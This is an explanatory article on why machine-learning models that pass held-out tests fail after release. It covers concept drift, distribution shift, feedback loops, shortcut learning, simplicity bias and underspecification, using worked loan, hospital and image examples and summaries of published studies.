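# Concept drift, shortcut learning and underspecification: why AI systems that pass their tests fail in use

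## What a trained model is expected to do, and three ways it can fail

A machine-learning model is a prediction rule that a computer has fitted to past examples. Banks use such models to predict whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals use them to predict whether a patient will get worse. Developers usually test a new model on examples kept out of its training and put it into use if it scores well enough. Some models pass this test but then perform badly in use.

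Three well-studied reasons for this are concept drift, shortcut learning and underspecification. In concept drift, the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes after the model is released. In shortcut learning, the model relies on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the developers' data but not reliably elsewhere. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well in testing but behave differently elsewhere, and nothing in the procedure determines which one the developers get.

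### Predictors, loss and risk

A predictor is a function f that takes an input X and returns a guess f(X) about an outcome Y. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the example of predicting the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. Of all the rules that use only the rings, the one that makes the fewest mistakes guesses "male" for up to eight rings and "female" for nine or more. It is still often wrong, because for most ring counts there are nearly as many males as females.

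A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. The simplest equals 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) distributed according to P

Here P is a probability distribution over pairs of input and outcome, so it gives the frequency of every combination. With the simple loss, the risk is the error rate. A predictor's risk depends on the distribution, so if P changes, the same model can have a different risk.

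Nobody knows P in practice. Developers have a finite set of examples, and training is a search for a function with a low average loss on them. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. It makes the function look better than it is, because the function was chosen to fit those examples. Developers therefore use a held-out test, in which they first split the data at random, then train on one part and measure the loss on the other.

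The random split matters because it makes the training and test data alike. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that training and test examples come from the same distribution if the same process generated them and the same method sampled them. Such data are usually called "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Under that condition, the held-out test measures the model's error rate very well. With 10,000 test examples and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points.

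But this precision applies to the distribution the test set was drawn from. It carries over to next year's cases only if they come from the same distribution, and randomly splitting old data doesn't ensure that they do. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes success in this sense as "more of the same".

Three measures of performance come up often. Accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the borrowers to whom it gives a 20% chance of default should default.

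A model can do well on one of these three measures and badly on another. If 92% of borrowers repay, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 92% accurate but useless, because it never identifies a defaulter. If every borrower's chance of default doubles, a model that had predicted those chances correctly still ranks the borrowers correctly, so its AUC does not fall, but its predicted probabilities are now half what they should be.

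### Kinds of distribution shift

Any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data in use is a distribution shift. To sort the possibilities, researchers split the joint distribution into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is the frequency of each kind of input, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given the input. Either can change without the other.

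In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are salaried and default at a rate of 4%, and the other half are self-employed and default at a rate of 12%. The bank then advertises to small businesses, and the self-employed share rises to three quarters. The overall default rate goes from 8% to 10%, but the rate within each group is unchanged, so a model that had both rates right is still right. The shift causes problems if the model was poor for the group that has grown, or if the new inputs are unlike anything in the training data. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons.

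In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes over time. If the mix of applicants stays half and half but the self-employed now default at a rate of 20%, a model that still predicts 12% for them is wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that moving the threshold for what counts as a positive case also changes P(Y|X). This would happen if the bank began to record a default after 60 days of missed payments instead of 90, even if borrowers behaved as before.

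Label shift is defined by splitting the joint distribution the other way round, as P(Y) P(X|Y). The frequency of the outcomes, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates the idea with medicine, where diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. Suppose that in autumn 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and that 80% of patients with flu and 10% of those without it have a fever. Of 1,000 patients, 80 have a fever with flu and 90 have a fever without it, so a patient with a fever has flu with probability 80/170, or 47%. In winter, 30% of patients have flu, but the fever rate in each group is the same. The counts are now 240 and 70, so the probability rises to 240/310, or 77%.

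So the label shift has changed P(Y|X) as well, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* records in its table of shifts. The categories therefore overlap. A label shift over time is usually a concept drift too, except where the input completely determines the outcome, so that P(Y|X) is 0 or 1 before and after. Label shift keeps its own name because it changes P(Y|X) in a predictable way. Given the new prevalence, Bayes' theorem yields the new P(Y|X) for every patient, and Lipton and colleagues estimate that prevalence without any new diagnoses.

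Most concept drift also changes P(X|Y), so the label-shift correction does not apply. For example, when the default rate among the self-employed rises from 12% to 20%, their share of defaulters rises from 75% to 83%.

### Two meanings of "concept drift"

Authors disagree about how much the term "concept drift" covers. In the wide sense, which is common in research on data streams (records that arrive continuously), it means any change over time in P(X, Y), including covariate shift. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) define it this way in *Characterizing Concept Drift*. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) mentions the narrower sense but uses the wide one because more and more publications do. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) also adopt the wide sense in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, then separate "real" drift, in P(Y|X), from "virtual" drift, in P(X) alone.

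The disagreement is about substance as well as habit. Webb and colleagues report one view that changes in P(Y|X) matter most, because they force an update of the model. Others reply that changes in P(X) matter too, because errors on one kind of case matter more when that kind of case becomes more common.

In the narrow sense, concept drift means only a change in P(Y|X). *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for drift detection, uses the term this way, whether or not P(X) also changes. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use a stricter definition that also requires P(X) to stay fixed, a condition that few hospitals will meet for long. A 2012 proposal made "dataset shift" the general term and "concept shift" one type of it, but usage remained inconsistent, and *From Concept Drift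 to Model Degradation* (2022) notes that new terms have appeared since.

From here on, concept drift means a change over time in P(Y|X), whatever happens to P(X). This narrow sense is more useful because it separates two problems that need different evidence. We can look for a change in P(X) using the inputs alone, but a change in P(Y|X) may not show up in them. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme example of a world where everything now called a cat becomes a dog, and vice versa, while the pictures stay the same. Without new labels, nobody could tell that anything had changed.

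### One loan model, three failures

Suppose a bank uses 200,000 past loans to build a model that estimates each applicant's chance of default. On a random fifth of the loans, kept out of training, the model has an AUC of 0.82 and good calibration. The bank puts it into use, and within two years it is making bad predictions. Here are three ways this could happen.

In one of them, the model is sound at release, but then interest rates jump. People with the same incomes and debts as earlier borrowers now default more often, so the model's estimates of default risk are too low. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives changes in the economy or in loan policy as the common example of concept shift in lending.

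In another case, borrowers with a given level of debt remain as risky as before, but the model was flawed from the start. For years the bank had sent applicants whose debts exceeded half their income to a specialist office. The office code was in the data and was correlated with default, so the model came to rely on it and largely ignore the debts themselves. The model still scored well on held-out loans because they had passed through the same offices. Then the bank closes the specialist office, heavily indebted applicants arrive with an ordinary code, and the model rates them as safe.

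In the last history, the bank ran its training program twice, using different random starting values for the model and a different random order of examples each time. Both models had an AUC of 0.82. For applicants with almost no credit history, one model's estimates were reasonable and the other's were far off, but these applicants were too rare in the data to affect the AUC. The bank had no reason to prefer either model, and it released the one with the bad estimates. The error became apparent when the bank began lending to students.

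These failures differ in where the fault lies on the day of release. With concept drift there is no fault yet, and no test that day could expose a change that has not happened, so the bank needs to watch the outcomes and update the model. With a shortcut the fault is in the rule the model has learned, and a test that breaks the link between the cue and the answer would reveal it. With underspecification the fault is in what D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. The bank's pipeline could return a good model or a bad one with the same score, and had no step for choosing between them. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this failure from a structural mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use.

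### Where the three overlap

The three failures differ in cause, and a single breakdown can have more than one cause. A shortcut does no harm while its cue still predicts the outcome, so it usually goes unnoticed until the distribution shifts. The bank, for example, might never have noticed a problem if the specialist office had stayed open. Sometimes releasing the model causes the shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* imagines a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts making decisions based on footwear, customers notice and all wear Oxfords, so shoes no longer predict who will repay.

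The same chapter describes a real start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without any information about the disease. The chapter classifies this as covariate shift because real patients would not differ in those ways. The differences could equally be called a shortcut that a classifier might learn.

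Because of underspecification, two runs of the same training can differ in whether they learn a shortcut, and in which one. If one of the bank's two runs had relied on the debts and the other on the office code, their held-out scores could have been identical. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found something similar in real models. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer and in the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

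The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that swap subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." A model gets these pairs wrong if it treats shared words as a sign that the first sentence implies the second. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the best copy did only modestly better than guessing, so probably none of them was free of the shortcut. The random choices in training seem to have determined how heavily each copy relied on it, a difference that did not show in the ordinary test scores.

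## How the relation between inputs and outcomes changes after release

A released model is a fixed function. It gives the same estimate for the same kind of applicant in its fifth year as in its first week, whatever has happened to borrowers in between. Let P_s be the distribution at the time of training, s, and P_t the distribution at some later time t. Concept drift has occurred between the two times if

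P_t(Y|X = x) ≠ P_s(Y|X = x)

for some inputs x that still occur at time t.

Drift in this sense can be harmless. If a bank rejects applicants whose chance of default exceeds 15%, and the chance for one group rises from 2% to 3%, the bank should still accept that group. The bank starts making wrong decisions when the true probability crosses 15% and the model's estimate does not.

Often the cause is something that the model does not have among its inputs. If we call it Z, then

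P_t(Y|X) = Σ_z P(Y|X, Z = z) P_t(Z = z|X)

P(Y|X) changes when Z, a variable missing from the model's inputs, becomes more or less common, even if the probability of the outcome given both X and Z stays the same. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, give the example of early COVID-19 models that had no input for vaccination. If 20% of unvaccinated patients with certain symptoms become seriously ill, and 5% of vaccinated ones do, the risk for a patient with those symptoms is 20% before the vaccine and 8% once 80% of such patients have had it. The paper classifies this example as covariate drift, but for a model without vaccination status as an input, P(Y|X) has changed. The same event can therefore be concept drift for one model and covariate drift for another with more inputs.

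### Four patterns over time

Khan and Sadaoui distinguish four ways in which a new relation can replace an old one. In abrupt drift, the change happens at a single moment. For example, during the first wave of COVID-19, shifts in the data changed the pattern of sepsis alerts in hospitals, and one hospital temporarily switched its alerts off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*.

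In gradual drift, the old and new relations coexist for a while, and the new one applies to a growing share of cases. This can happen to a fraud detector for online payments when customers move to mobile wallets. Customers switch at different times, so the detector has to handle both payment habits at once.

Incremental drift passes through intermediate stages. One example is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports EuroSCORE's results on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6% on average. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%.

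A fixed model's average prediction can rise only if the recorded characteristics of the patients change. Surgeons were therefore operating on patients who were riskier by EuroSCORE's measure, yet fewer of them died. A change in the mix of patients alone could hardly explain this. The original study mentions better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare, which may also have made surgeons more willing to operate. The model's AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, with no systematic decline, so anyone who monitored only how well it ranked patients by risk would have missed the problem.

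In recurring drift, an earlier relation between inputs and outcomes returns, as it can with the seasons. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) may contain an example. The paper describes a classifier that identifies internet-connected devices by their network traffic. The researchers left it unchanged for two years and scored it every week. The share of traffic it identified correctly fell for at least ten devices. For one hub that share recovered, which is consistent with the device going back to its old behaviour. Some traffic also changed without any loss of accuracy.

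### What makes the relation change

P(Y|X) can change because the world changes, as when heart surgery improves, a new strain of a disease appears or interest rates rise. It can also change when only the way the world is recorded changes, as with the bank's new definition of default. Rotalinti and colleagues, an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, list revised diagnostic criteria and the move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases as medical examples.

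Changes to instruments can have a similar effect on the input side. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an AI system for breast-cancer screening that began recalling three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the model had not changed. They class this as covariate drift because the update altered the images. The update probably changed P(Y|X) too, since a given pattern of pixels no longer came from the same kind of tissue. Rotalinti and colleagues also count a change to a model's decision threshold as concept drift, although it changes only the model's decisions, not P(Y|X).

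Other changes come from opponents who want the model to fail. Some malicious software generates many domain names to contact its operators, and security firms train detectors to recognise those names. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three such detectors on data from years after their training. When trained on 2017 data, the detectors missed a substantial share of the names that later algorithms produced. When trained on 2023 data, they had low error rates at first, but these rose quickly within one or two years.

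New algorithms produce new-looking names, so P(X) changes as well. Payment fraud can be harder to see. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes fraudsters who change their methods while copying the statistical profile of legitimate transactions. The payments look the same as before, but a larger share of the normal-looking ones is fraudulent.

### When a model changes the outcomes it predicts

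A model can also cause concept drift by being useful. Suppose that, at release, a hospital model correctly estimates that patients with certain vital signs have a 30% chance of getting worse. The hospital has set it to alert staff whenever the estimate exceeds 20%. Over the next year, 1,000 such patients arrive, and the model alerts staff to each one.

Staff act on 80% of the alerts, and treatment prevents half of the deteriorations among the patients they treat. Of the 200 untreated patients, 60 get worse. Of the 800 treated ones, 120 do, where 240 would have done so without treatment. The medical record now contains 1,000 patients with these vital signs, of whom 180 got worse, or 18%. In general,

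new risk = old risk × (1 − share of alerts acted on × share of events that treatment prevents)

which here is 30% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 18%.

The record does not contain what would have happened without the alerts, so someone who compares the predictions with the outcomes will wrongly conclude that the model overestimates risk. Its AUC may also fall, because the patients it flagged now have outcomes closer to everyone else's. Retraining the model on these records is a worse mistake. The new version estimates the risk at 18%, which is below the threshold, and raises no alert. Staff then stop giving the extra treatment and the risk goes back to 30%.

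Van Calster and colleagues describe the same difficulty and add that staff may take measurements more carefully once they know a model uses them, which also changes the meaning of the inputs. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* is a plan for updating T-MACS, a model that helps emergency doctors diagnose heart problems. It gives the model's own use as one reason to expect its performance to decline. Because it is a study protocol, it does not measure how much of any decline comes from that use.

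In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the loop using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. They varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. They then measured each model's specificity, the share of patients without the event for whom it raised no alert. They always set the alert threshold low enough to catch 90% of the events.

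Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes three scenarios. In the first, a hospital used a mortality model and then retrained it on the resulting records. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. In the second, the hospital used a kidney-injury model before building a mortality model. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the signs that used to precede death did so less reliably, and the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. In the third, the hospital used both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

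The simulation is good evidence that the mechanism can do serious damage, including to models that other teams build later. It doesn't show how often this happens in real hospitals, because the researchers had to assume how doctors would respond and how effective treatment would be. They recommend that hospitals record which patients' care a prediction has influenced. Without that record, it is hard to distinguish a model that overestimates risk from one that has helped to reduce it.

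### Why a fall in performance is not proof of concept drift

Most evidence about ageing models consists of performance scores over time, and these can worsen even if P(Y|X) has not changed. In the earlier bank example, salaried applicants default at a rate of 4% and self-employed applicants at 12%. Suppose a model has both rates right. A common measure of such predictions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where default counts as 1, repayment counts as 0, and a lower score is better. The model's Brier score is 0.072 when the two groups are equally large and 0.089 when the self-employed share rises to three quarters. The score is almost a quarter worse, though every estimate is still correct, because more of the bank's customers are now from the group whose behaviour is harder to predict.

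Rotalinti and colleagues also warn that changes in the inputs or in the frequency of outcomes can produce the same fall in performance as concept drift. In a fraud experiment in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), for example, the F1 score of an unchanged detector fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive time windows. (F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of frauds caught.) The steepest fall came as the fraud rate dropped from 3.49% to 3.13%, and rarer fraud lowers F1 even if the detector works as well as before. A detector trained on the third window scored 0.30 on the first and only 0.22 on the fourth. Age cannot explain that difference, since the fourth window was closer in time to the training data than the first, so the fourth was probably harder.

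One way to avoid this problem is to compare an old model with a new one on the same cases. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) does this for models of suicide risk, using a model trained in the same year as the test as the baseline. With two of the training methods, models that were eight years old had an AUC more than 17% below the baseline. The paper's proposed method had an eight-year average loss of 7.65%. Another method had a loss of only 5.16%, largely because it was weaker to begin with.

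This design controls for the general difficulty of the cases. It doesn't isolate changes in P(Y|X), because a new model may also do better if it was trained on kinds of patients that were rare when the old one was trained.

### Studies of ageing models

The broadest study is by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They used 32 datasets (delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel) and four types of model. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it a random number of days later. They then divided the later error by the error at the time of training:

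E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ the date of training and dT the model's age in days. Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. That figure covers a wide range, from slow growth in error to a sudden collapse after a year of good predictions.

Vela and colleagues argue that "AI aging" is separate from concept drift. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes. They also chose the training dates at random, which they say minimises the effect of drift in the data. On the same weather data, a neural network deteriorated after a year while a linear model stayed accurate.

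The argument is too strong, because a fixed function's expected error stays constant as long as P(X, Y) does. If the error really does grow with age, the distribution must have changed. Choosing training dates at random doesn't prevent this, because the data can still change over the dT days. The comparison does show that the same change can ruin one model and barely affect another.

The results also don't show that P(Y|X) in particular had changed. A random forest, one of the four model types, predicts averages of outcomes in its training data, so it can't predict a share price above the range in that data, even if P(Y|X) stays the same. Some errors also rose and fell on a yearly cycle. On the weather data, this cycle was stronger for a neural network trained on three months of data than for one trained on a full year, because three months don't cover every season.

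Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, studied 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the UK between 2012 and March 2019. They trained five models on the operations up to 2016 and tested them month by month on the rest, alongside EuroSCORE II, the successor to EuroSCORE. A combined measure of ranking, calibration and clinical usefulness declined for every model, though mostly by a small amount. Over the test period, the fitted trend in AUC fell from 0.843 to about 0.825 for the best model overall and from 0.831 to about 0.795 for the neural network.

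The inputs changed here too. The mix of urgent and planned operations shifted sharply in late 2017 and mid-2018, at about the same times as the models' performance dropped. Dong and colleagues also retrained a model every month to see which variables mattered, and found that the importance of age and urgency fluctuated. The relation between those variables and death may have changed, but a different mix of patients can have the same effect, so the study does not establish the cause.

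*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that used 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland. Models that predicted at emergency admission whether a patient would die stayed useful for more than a year and then gradually declined. Cross-validation, a form of held-out testing that rotates which part of the old data is set aside, did not predict how long the models would stay useful.

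In the other study, researchers trained seven models to predict acute kidney injury, using 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed at about 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients with kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%. Guan and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration both to this fall and to a change in how the predictors related to the outcome. Together with EuroSCORE's record, this loss of calibration is better evidence of a change in P(Y|X) than a falling AUC would be.

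### Measurements of systems in use

In most of these studies, the researchers ran the models on old data, and no doctor had acted on the predictions. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The table compares the systems' results before release with those from the seventh month of use onward. A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a negative intercept means they are too high on average.

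| System | AUC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: patients getting worse on wards | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.41 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.17 |
| D: bad outcomes after a scan | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.19 |

Calibration of the ward and sepsis systems worsened within the first six months, but the AUC fell by only 0.01. Kopanitsa links the decline mainly to changes in how the hospital recorded its data. Vital signs and laboratory results were more often missing or late when the model made its prediction. In the ward system, the standardised association between missing inputs and the calibration slope was −0.42. The association for changes in patient demographics was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

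These are associations from four systems in one organisation, and Kopanitsa does not claim that they are causal. The feedback loop is another possible explanation, because the two systems that overestimated risk the most were the two whose scores prompted staff to step in. However, the share of patients with the predicted event barely changed in either system, and calibration had no clear association with how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts. The study can't show whether the feedback loop contributed, because there is no record of what would have happened to patients without the alerts.

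*From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. By the second test window, a much smaller share of the customers it flagged left, although it still flagged nearly the same share of those who did leave. The operator's indicators of changed and missing inputs did not explain the drop. It could have come from a change in P(Y|X), for example because fewer customers were leaving overall, or from a change in how the inputs combine, which indicators that check one input at a time can miss.

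Two recent hospital studies report that a model performed worse on later patients, but neither clearly shows concept drift. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* found a marked loss of calibration in a later group, with a slope of 0.58, although neither the inputs nor the outcome rate had measurably changed. This is consistent with concept drift, but the later group had only 152 patients, too few to rule out moderate changes in the inputs, and a low slope is also the usual sign of a model that fitted its training data too closely. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest fall in AUC when a model for predicting death after surgery went into use. The model was trained on both inpatients and outpatients but used only on inpatients. Ranking patients by risk is harder when they are more alike, so this difference could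 explain some or all of the fall.

Long records of unchanged models in use are scarce. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review of clinical prediction models, reports that few studies follow a model for more than 12 months. The review describes loss of calibration within one to three years as common, but also includes a model whose calibration slope stayed stable for about three years.

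## How a model comes to rely on the wrong cue

The bank model learned the wrong rule, relying on an office code instead of debts, and still passed its held-out test. Many other rules can also pass that test.

### Four nested classes of rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four classes, each contained in the one before:

- all possible rules, most of them useless
- rules that give the right answers on the training examples, including those that only fit accidents of these examples (overfitting)
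- rules that also pass a held-out test
- the intended rule, which keeps working when the data change in ways that should not matter

A shortcut passes the held-out test but is not the intended rule, and it fails on data that differ systematically from the training set.

In one demonstration, researchers trained a small network with three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement. But when location no longer matched the category, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use the objects' location and ignore their shape.

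At least three rules would have passed the held-out test: one based on shape, one based on location, and one that counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over the other two. A test with random positions exposed the location rule, and a test with random sizes would expose the pixel-counting rule, whereas a larger held-out set would have exposed neither.

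This network learned location because its first layer has a separate weight for every pixel, so it can solve the task by adding the brightness in two corners and subtracting the brightness in the other two. Recognising a star by its shape is harder, because the network must combine many neighbouring pixels everywhere a star might appear. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. How easy a rule is to learn therefore depends on the network as well as on the pictures.

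### A cue in the data and a method that picks it up

A model can learn a shortcut only if its training data contain a cue that tends to accompany the right answer. Cows usually stand on grass, so in most collections of photographs a model can identify cows fairly well by detecting grass. A bigger collection doesn't help if its cows are also on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues report that even very large datasets usually contain many such cues.

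A model can learn to rely on any feature that separates the categories well enough, because the loss depends on whether its answers are right, regardless of how it reached them. For example, networks trained on ordinary photographs rely heavily on texture. When shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, they classify it as an elephant.

Sometimes a model relies on the wrong cue because that cue is the best predictor in the training data. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) includes an experiment in which a network has to tell coloured handwritten digits from 0 to 4 apart from those from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a rule based on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label for 80% of the digits in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, so any method that minimises training error will use colour. When the match fell to 10%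 in testing, the network's accuracy was 23.7%, while a network trained on grey versions of the digits scored 73.0%.

That result needs no special theory, but it is harder to explain why models often learn to rely on an easy cue when another feature predicts the label equally well or better.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training methods to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they could measure exactly how simple each feature was. Their measure was the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes as well as that feature allows. If every positive example has a value above 0.1 and every negative one a value below −0.1, one cut is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along the line, separating them takes four cuts.

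Researchers tested which features a trained network used by shuffling one feature's values among the examples, which broke its link with the label, while leaving everything else unchanged. The network depended on that feature if performance dropped to chance, and ignored it if performance stayed the same.

In one test, the data had one simple feature and 249 banded ones, and any one of the 250 was enough for perfect classification. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's ability to separate the classes to chance, while shuffling all 249 banded features had no effect on it. Networks given the same number of examples without the simple feature learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the first network did not lack the capacity or data to learn them.

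Shah and colleagues got the same result with images that placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks classified these perfectly from the digit alone and were unaffected when the researchers shuffled the photographs. GoogLeNet, one of the four, scored 95.4% when the vehicles were the only cue.

They also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer of k units and d inputs. One input is simple, one has three bands, and the rest are noise. After a fixed number of training steps, each hidden unit's weight on the simple input has a size of about 2/√k, and its weight on the banded input is at most of the order of

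1 / (√(dk) · log d)

So the weight on the simple input is larger than the weight on the banded one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √d, even if the gap between the classes is much narrower on the simple input.

This happens because of how the weights change in the first few training steps. On the banded input, one class sits at 0 and the other at −1 and +1. Raising a weight on this input helps with the examples at +1 and hurts with those at −1, so the two effects nearly cancel and the weight hardly changes. On the simple input, every example pushes the weight in the same direction.

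The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, though that layer can be very wide, and the experiments used artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such studies relied on partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a rigorous definition, but it also covers only networks with one hidden layer. For the large networks used in practice, simplicity bias is a plausible explanation with experimental support but no general proof.

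The harm can also occur without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can do worse on one group than another simply because that group's examples are more complex for the network, even when the two groups are equally represented in the data.

### Why learning stops once a cue works

Simplicity bias explains why a network learns the easy cue first. *Gradient Starvation* offers a reason why it often doesn't learn the others afterwards.

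Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and the network produces a score ŷ whose sign is its answer. The usual loss for such tasks, cross-entropy, is

ℓ = log(1 + exp(−yŷ))

Training changes the network in proportion to the slope of this loss. For each example, the size of the slope is

α = 1 / (1 + exp(yŷ))

which equals the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer. At the start the score is 0 and α is 0.5. Once a cue has made the network 99% confident of the right answer, α is 0.01, so the example has only a fiftieth of its original influence. Any other feature in that example has to be learned through the same α. By the time the network might pick up the shape of the cow, the grass has already used up most of the training signal.

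The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that frequent features can slow down the learning of rare ones in this way. *Gradient Starvation* turns the idea into a theorem. It treats a very wide network as a linear function of its parameters, which is a common approximation, and splits what the network can learn from the data into separate features. Each feature j has a strength s_j, and z_j* is the network's response to it at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

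dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

Making feature 1 stronger weakens the network's response to feature 2, even though feature 2 has not changed. The theorem shows that this happens with two classes and two features if feature 1 is the stronger, the features overlap slightly in the training examples, and training includes a small penalty on large parameters. The paper also reports effects consistent with the theorem in ordinary networks, which do not meet these assumptions.

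The paper illustrates the point with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network can reach zero loss on the book by following the arrows, and after that nothing in training pushes it to learn chess. The arrows are harmful only because the network learns nothing else from a book that contains plenty of information about chess.

Gradient starvation can also be useful, but only if the strongest features keep predicting the outcome after release. In that case, ignoring the weaker features keeps the network from fitting noise.

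### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Suppose 10,000 photographs each show a land bird or a water bird, and the background matches the bird in 9,500 of them. A model that classifies the birds by background alone is 95% accurate, but it gets all 500 exceptions wrong. If the background matches the bird in only half the photographs it classifies in use, its accuracy falls to 50%.

More generally, let q be the share of cases in which the cue agrees with the label. Then

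accuracy = q × (accuracy where the cue agrees) + (1 − q) × (accuracy where it does not)

A rule that uses only the background is right on every image where the background matches the bird and wrong on every other image, so its overall accuracy equals q, the share of images that match. A model that uses the bird itself is right 93% of the time on any background. If q is 95% in the held-out data, a developer who chooses by held-out accuracy will pick the background rule. With q at 50% in use, that rule's accuracy is 50%, which is 43 percentage points lower than the other model's.

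This can happen without concept drift. If the bird is visible in every photograph, the right answer for a given photograph is the same as before, so P(Y|X) has not changed. Only the mix of photographs has changed, and this covariate shift would not change the accuracy of the bird-based model.

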